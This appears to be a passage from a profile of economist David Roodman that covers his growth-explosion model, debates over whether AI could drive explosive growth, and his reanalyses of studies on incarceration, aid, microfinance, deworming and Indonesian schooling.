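The next table compares actual growth with the rates Roodman's curve implies if the explosion comes in 2047 and chance is left out. The actual figures, which combine countries at market exchange rates, come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026).

| Year | Actual growth | Growth implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.0% | 6.7% |
| 2021 | 6.5% | 7.0% |
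| 2022 | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| 2023 | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 2.9% | 7.9% |
| 2025 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 2026 | 2.6% (projected) | 8.6% |

Over the seven years, actual output grew by about 19%, while the curve implies about 67%. The IMF's headline measure gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster, and is closer to the way Roodman's series values output. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports growth on this measure of 3.5% in 2025 and a projected 3.1% in 2026. Even these rates are less than half what the curve implies.

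The pandemic explains the slump of 2020 and much of the rebound in 2021, but not growth in the five years since. A model with chance built in allows for some bad years, but the recent errors continue the run of low values that began in 1990. That pattern suggests a lasting cause, such as the fall in birth rates.

The current pause in acceleration is also large by historical standards. The economy grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without speeding up, whereas output rose only 1.7-fold during the period of slow growth from 200 BCE to 1000 CE. In Roodman's equation the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so the recent pause is the more serious departure from the model, although it is much shorter in years.

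Seven years of slow growth nevertheless have little effect on the projected date. With *B* and *s* unchanged, entering actual output for 2026 in Roodman's equation moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2051, and the equation still gives a current growth rate of about 7%. A full re-estimate would probably move the date further. The model can thus overestimate growth year after year and still project an explosion around mid-century, which makes it a poor guide to the near future and hard to refute quickly.

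The shortfall is weaker evidence about AI. Davidson claims that growth could explode if AI replaces most human labour, and slow growth before that happens does not contradict him. So far AI has affected world growth mainly through investment. Xinhua reported that in October 2026 the IMF raised its growth forecast for the year by 0.1 percentage points because the AI boom had more than offset the damage from conflict in the Middle East. The IMF expected the United States to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

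### Whether AI could restart acceleration

Current estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several, starting from trend growth of 2.07% a year. One scenario, from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, adds 0.12 percentage points. Another uses the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

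Much of the disagreement is about how completely machines can replace people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human labour is the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth. If AI guided the work and robots did it, factories could produce more robots and factories without waiting for workers. The paper adds that living things can multiply within days or weeks, so there is no obvious physical reason why industry could not eventually grow very fast too.

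The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have shown that if production needs many different tasks, even one essential task that stays slow can limit the growth of everything else. Davidson replied that firms might find ways to do without such tasks, and that partial automation could still raise growth for a time. Despite these objections, he put the chance that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth at more than a third.

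More recent research has not settled the matter. According to the survey in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a 2026 paper by Charles Jones contrasts explosive growth with growth held back by bottlenecks, and Davidson has set out the demanding conditions under which automated AI research would lead to an explosion. The survey also describes the "productivity J-curve" of Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Firms that adopt a major new technology first spend heavily on reorganising their work, and official statistics miss much of this investment, so the measured gains come late. Weak growth today is therefore compatible with a large effect later, but not evidence for one.

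Research on AI software tests more directly whether the feedback has begun. In the equation that Li and colleagues use, better software does more research, which produces still better software. Progress explodes if the returns to extra research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their central estimate of the ratio of the two, taken from other researchers, is about 1.39, above the threshold of 1. The resulting growth exponent is 0.39, compared with Roodman's 0.552 for world output. If software capability starts out doubling about every 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in under 17 months in the version of the equation without random variation.

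Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running AI coding agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but the time agents spend running is a poor measure of useful research. Even a real explosion in software would not raise world output as much unless machines could also take over the physical work that most production still needs.

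## How Roodman re-examines published research

Most of Roodman's work for Open Philanthropy has dealt with much narrower questions than world economic growth. According to his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman*, he "red-teams" the research behind possible grants, meaning he looks for weak points in his own side's case.

### From a grant to a rebuilt study

Roodman told Wiblin and Harris that a review usually starts with a decision about money. For example, Open Philanthropy had begun to fund campaigns to reduce incarceration in the United States, and it needed to know whether success would increase crime. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Roodman (2017) phrased the question as "what if we're wrong?" The subject had seemed boring to him until he learned that grants depended on the answer.

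He then collects studies by following citations, searching the web and asking authors what he has missed. For the prison review he found about three dozen that used randomised experiments or quasi-experiments. A quasi-experiment compares similar people whom the law or an administrative procedure happened to treat differently, such as defendants assigned more or less at random to strict or lenient judges.

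Next he asks the researchers for their data and computer code. If they don't provide them, he tries to rebuild the data from public sources. For the prison review, he obtained or rebuilt the data for seven of the 15 central American studies and for one Italian study. Other researchers told him they had lost the code, couldn't share it because of confidentiality rules or had more pressing work. The review took the equivalent of a year of full-time work, most of it spent on those eight studies.

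Once he has the data, Roodman tries to reproduce the main result. He never gets an exact match without the authors' own files, but he usually gets close and rarely gets a result that contradicts the original. He mostly reuses the old data, so a match shows only that the authors' calculations were sound. This differs from the replications that have embarrassed psychologists, in which researchers repeated experiments on new people and often got different results.

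Problems usually appear when he probes the result. He removes control variables, narrows the sample and draws graphs until he can see which part of the data produces the finding. Then he checks whether small, reasonable changes make the finding disappear and whether something else could explain it. About half the studies he rebuilt for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy still convinced him afterward. There were few of these studies and he did not choose them at random, so that share is weak evidence of how much of social science is wrong.

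### Prison and crime

*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017) separates three effects of prison. Deterrence is when people avoid crime for fear of prison. Incapacitation is when prisoners can't commit crimes outside because they are locked up. Aftereffects are increases or decreases in how much crime people commit after release. Roodman found serious problems in seven of the eight studies he rebuilt, and he came to interpret four of them quite differently.

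One of these studies, by the economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, tested whether California's 1994 "three strikes" law deterred crime. Under the law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one. Helland and Tabarrok compared released prisoners who had two strikes with others who had been tried twice for serious or violent felonies but convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. The rearrest rate was about 15% lower for those with two strikes. This effect was modest given that the law had roughly quadrupled their expected sentence for the next felony. The same comparison showed an effect in Texas, which had a similar law, but not in Illinois or New York, which did not.

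Roodman found the problem by accident when he split the result by type of crime in order to put a price on the crimes prevented. Arrests for drug crimes were 31% lower in the two-strike group, but arrests for the major crimes the FBI tracks were only 0.3% lower. That second estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a moderate effect on serious crime remains possible.

The groups also differed from the start. People with two strikes averaged 7.57 earlier arrests, compared with 8.53 in the other group. (A sentence in Roodman's report reverses these figures, but his table and his argument both support this order.) The two-strike group therefore began with 11% fewer arrests, which could account for much of the 15% difference afterwards. In Texas the gap was much wider, at 5.64 against 9.34.

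In *The Roodman Replication*, Tabarrok (2017) replied that the paper had replicated apart from an error in one table. He disagreed with some of Roodman's conclusions but chose not to argue. He also called a replication project of this size nearly unprecedented in economics.

The economist David Abrams had studied another kind of deterrent, state laws that add prison time for crimes committed with a gun. Most convicted armed robbers would be in prison for the first few years even without the added time, so a quick fall in gun robberies would point to deterrence. In about 500 of the largest police jurisdictions, gun robberies were about 6% lower one year after such a law took effect and 16% lower after three years, while gun assaults hardly changed.

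Roodman went back to the monthly reports that police forces send to the FBI. They contain many zeros, some because no crimes occurred and others because nobody sent in a figure. New York's police, for example, reported 251 gun robberies in May 2002 and none from June onwards. Abrams's data appear to include those zeros as real counts. Roodman marked suspicious zeros as missing and filled each gap with several plausible values, so that his results would reflect the uncertainty. He also raised the share of the population covered from about 40% to 80%.

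When Roodman treated missing figures differently, the drop in gun robberies after the laws became hard to distinguish from an existing trend, even in Abrams's original jurisdictions. Wider coverage and monthly data further weakened the evidence for a drop, and one version of the analysis suggested that the laws increased gun robberies. Roodman could not tell which differences between the two datasets mattered most, so his work is stronger evidence that the original result is fragile than that the laws had no effect.

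Two studies of Georgia's prisons seemed to show that longer stays make people less likely to return. In one, the economist Ilyana Kuziemko compared prisoners on either side of a cut-off in the points formula that the parole board used to recommend release dates. She found that each extra month in prison reduced the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points. Roodman grew suspicious when he graphed the data, because the link between time served and returning to prison looked almost mechanical.

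Parole was another possible explanation. Suppose two people receive three-year sentences. One serves all three years, while the other gets out after two and spends the third on parole. A researcher follows each of them for three years after release. During the first of those years, only the person on parole can be sent back to prison without a trial for missing an appointment or failing a drug test. Early release can therefore increase returns to prison even if it has no effect on crime.

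Roodman called this parole bias and could find no earlier discussion of it. He could not prove that it explained the Georgia results. When he reanalyzed the second study, by Peter Ganong, Roodman stopped counting people who returned to prison only because they had lost their parole. This may have removed some real crimes too, because officials can revoke parole instead of prosecuting. He treated both studies as neutral.

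Parole bias can also make prison look more harmful than it is. If a strict judge gives a longer sentence but the parole board releases the person at the usual time, the extra sentence becomes extra parole, during which the person can be sent back to prison. Roodman acknowledged that parole bias could, in principle, produce nearly all the published results on prison's aftereffects. He thought this unlikely, partly because two of the studies that compared judges came from Washington and Chicago, where parole boards had little or no say over release.

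One of the simplest studies, by Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael, convinced Roodman most easily. In August 2006 Italy released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, and some kinds of crime jumped the next month. Buonanno and Raphael estimated an extra 18 crimes a year for each person released, mainly thefts and robberies. Italy imprisons far fewer people than the United States, so its prisoners may be more criminal on average, but Roodman found a similar pattern in California. After a 2011 reform there, each year of imprisonment avoided led to about 6.7 more property crimes, with no clear change in violent crime.

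The table shows how he combined the three effects, and a rival reading he constructed to test his own. Each entry is the effect of imprisoning fewer people.

| Effect | Roodman's reading | Devil's-advocate reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No change in crime | Slightly more crime |
| Incapacitation | More crime | More crime |
| Aftereffects | Less crime | More crime |
| Total | No change | More crime |

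Roodman's best estimate was that, at current US incarceration levels, imprisoning slightly more or fewer people has no net effect on crime outside prison. This estimate depends on the aftereffects of imprisonment, since without them his evidence implies that fewer prisoners means more crime. Five studies measured both incapacitation and aftereffects in the same place, and in four of them the aftereffects cancelled or outweighed the benefit of incapacitation. In Washington, for instance, drug defendants who happened to get stricter judges were at least as likely to be rearrested within four years as those who got lenient ones, although they had spent more of that time locked up.

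However, Roodman was least able to check this part of the review. Of the four supporting studies, he had data only for the one from Washington, which was too imprecise to show whether the total effect was to raise or lower crime. The other three teams did not provide their data. He had found serious problems in almost every study whose data he had, and he concluded that even the best research on prisons was less reliable than it looked. Zero is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but a substantial effect in either direction is possible.

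### The break-even calculation

Holden Karnofsky, then Roodman's boss, worried that this conclusion suited Open Philanthropy too well and had him argue the other side. As devil's advocate, Roodman accepted the mild deterrence that Helland, Tabarrok and Abrams reported and took the Georgia studies at face value. On those assumptions, prison reduces crime before, during and after the sentence.

Roodman estimated that keeping one person out of prison for a year is worth $92,000 to society. A year of liberty accounts for $50,000 of this, and most of the rest is money that taxpayers save. On his devil's-advocate reading of the evidence, which is the least favourable to releasing people, the extra crime would cost between $22,000 and $92,000, depending on how one prices crime. The high figure comes from surveys that asked people what they would pay for a 10% fall in crime. Roodman distrusted it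 because most people don't know how much crime there is near them. Even using that figure, the benefits of releasing people roughly equalled the costs.

The exact match is a coincidence, and the result depends heavily on the value placed on liberty. If a year of freedom were worth $25,000, the benefit would fall to $67,000 and the worst case would favour prison. The calculation leaves out crimes committed inside prisons, which would strengthen the case against prison. Roodman had little data on these crimes, and he suspected that the sceptics he most wanted to persuade would not care about them.

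In a later essay, *Prison And Crime*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared Roodman's review with two others. He called Roodman's one of the most careful reviews he had seen on any topic, but treated it as the case against prison because of Open Philanthropy's campaigning. He largely agreed with Roodman on deterrence, estimating that each extra year on a sentence deters about 1% of crime, which is probably too little to justify longer sentences by itself. He also thought incapacitation matters far more than deterrence.

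Researchers still dispute whether prison makes people more likely to offend after release. Berger and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021 for an organisation that favours tough sentencing, and found no substantial evidence that it does overall. If they are right, Roodman's estimate of zero net effect understates how much prison reduces crime, because no later increase in offending would offset the crimes that prison prevents while people are inside.

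### Aid, small loans and solar storms

Roodman taught himself statistics from a study of foreign aid by Craig Burnside and David Dollar. In 2000 they reported that aid speeds up growth in countries with good economic policies, which gave donors a simple rule for choosing where to spend. Working under the economist William Easterly, Roodman rebuilt their data and added more countries and later years. Aid then seemed to slow growth in countries with good policies. Neither he nor Easterly believed either result. A finding that reverses when similar data are added is a poor guide to policy, even if the original calculation can be reproduced.

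A well-known study of small loans in Bangladesh proved even less stable. The study was not an experiment, so it used a complicated set of equations to separate the effect of the loans from other influences, and it found that the loans reduced poverty. Roodman wrote a program to repeat the analysis and at first found the opposite. He had made an error, but it should not have changed the result so much. He eventually showed that the data fitted both conclusions almost equally well. The first randomised trials of such loans later found essentially no effect on poverty. Experiences like this have made him trust simple methods more than complicated ones.

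Roodman has also scrutinized forecasts. In 2015 he examined warnings that a solar storm could destroy the large transformers that power grids depend on. One widely reported estimate put the chance of a storm as big as the record storm of 1859 at about 12% per decade. It was based on a power law, a curve on which extreme events are relatively common. Roodman instead fitted a more flexible family of curves to the largest magnetic disturbances since 1957 and estimated the chance at 0 to 4%. He warned that a few decades of data can't rule out a much larger storm.

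### Deworming and acting on weak evidence

GiveWell, which recommended charities that give children deworming pills, needed to know whether the benefits last. The main evidence came from an experiment in 75 schools in western Kenya by Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, the economist whose population model Roodman later adapted. The treated children attended school more, and follow-up work found that they earned more as adults.

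Miguel and Kremer sorted the schools by area and size, then counted "one, two, three" down the list to form three groups that would start treatment at different times. Because this was not strictly random, Roodman looked for signs that it had made the groups unequal. He worked out each school's altitude, since worms are less common on higher ground, and found little difference between the groups. This was a good test because Miguel and Kremer had not used altitude themselves. Roodman accepted the study after trying hard to discredit it.

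A second source of support did not hold up when Roodman re-examined it. The economist Hoyt Bleakley had studied a campaign against hookworm in the American South about a century ago and reported sharp rises in schooling and later in earnings. Roodman and his assistants typed in figures for about a thousand counties from old books and added much fuller census records. In the fuller data, poorer areas had been catching up gradually for a long time, with no sudden change when the campaign arrived. Bleakley's companion paper on malaria found that eradication raised later earnings in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, and that finding mostly held up.

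The case for deworming now depended mainly on evidence from Kenya. Some public-health researchers thought it absurd to recommend a treatment based on one positive study. Roodman replied that a standard statistical test gives the probability of seeing such data if the pills do nothing, while a funder wants the probability that the pills work, given the data. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior, an estimate of the likely effect made before seeing the results, and the prior matters a great deal when evidence is weak.

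Roodman imagined combining the Kenyan results, the less encouraging studies and general knowledge about helping young children. The combined estimate might leave a 20 or 30% chance that deworming has no benefit or does harm, but the average effect would still be positive. The pills are cheap and have few side effects, so he thought a funder who wants to do the most good on average should pay for them.

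Roodman had only sketched this argument and had not yet done the formal calculation. He also worried about a weakness in it. If researchers test ten similar treatments and funders pick the one with the best result, that result may be due to luck. A prior that takes account of the other nine would lower the estimate. The argument did not persuade the leading sceptics.

### Schooling and adult pay

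Roodman has continued this work since the growth paper. In Open Philanthropy's *Does putting kids in school now put money in their pockets later?*, he describes reanalysing a famous study by the economist Esther Duflo to help the organisation decide whether to fund education in poorer countries. Indonesia built a huge number of primary schools in the 1970s. In *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, Duflo (2000) used differences between regions to estimate that each extra year of schooling raised wages by 6.8 to 10.6%.

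Duflo compared men young enough to use the new schools with older men, in regions that got many schools and regions that got few. If young men had caught up in pay in the regions that got many, the schools were the likely reason. In the 2023 version of his comment, Roodman points out that young workers in those regions would seem to have caught up even if the schools had done nothing. Pay differs less among younger workers than among older ones, whatever their schooling, and the government built more schools where education had been poor.

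To test for this, Roodman followed the same generations later in their careers and looked for a change in trend at the time the schools opened. He also corrected errors in the data. *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia* (Roodman 2022, last revised October 2025) concludes that the main estimates are generally not robust. The building programme had too weak an effect on schooling to give a reliable estimate of how schooling affects pay. Schooling may still affect pay, but this episode is poor evidence of how much.

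Researchers sometimes dispute how Roodman rebuilds their datasets. The economist Gaurav Khanna had shared data and code with Roodman and answered his comments by email from January 2022. In a published reply, Khanna defended how he had drawn his graphs and objected that Roodman had built a different dataset, linking sources across decades and dropping certain districts. When two versions of a dataset disagree, the newer one is not automatically better, and each choice in both versions has to be justified.

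### Choosing what to check

The prison review also exposed a weakness in Roodman's method. Karnofsky asked Roodman how he had chosen which studies to investigate closely, and Roodman realised he had no good answer. He had been more willing to scrutinise results that threatened Open Philanthropy's plans. He thought his stronger bias was a general distrust of anyone who claims a large effect without an experiment, but the problem remains, because a reviewer who looks harder at unwelcome studies will find more faults in them, even if the welcome ones are just as bad.

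He responded by writing to the researchers behind every modern American study in the review that he had not yet rebuilt. None supplied more data, so the studies he had tested were still only those with public data or cooperative authors, who may be more careful than average.

Roodman first tried pre-registration in his work on Bleakley's papers, especially the one on malaria. He posted his planned analysis on an independent website so that others could see whether he departed from it after seeing the results. Pre-registration limits the temptation to keep trying methods until a study fails. It is less useful for discoveries like the one he made in Georgia, where he noticed parole bias only by exploring the data.

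Few outsiders have checked Roodman's own work as closely. He sends drafts to the original authors and posts his code and, where he is allowed to, the data. But Open Philanthropy accepted the prison findings without controversy, and he heard little from supporters of tougher sentencing, who he suspected had not read them.

Academics have little reason to do this work, because challenging senior colleagues is risky and journals prefer new findings. Roodman guessed that a journal's reviewers spend a few thousand dollars' worth of time on a paper that might affect billions in spending. He suggested that foundations and governments pay for deeper checks before they rely on such research. He also hoped that anyone doing these checks would pre-register their plans and publish the results whether or not they found a mistake.
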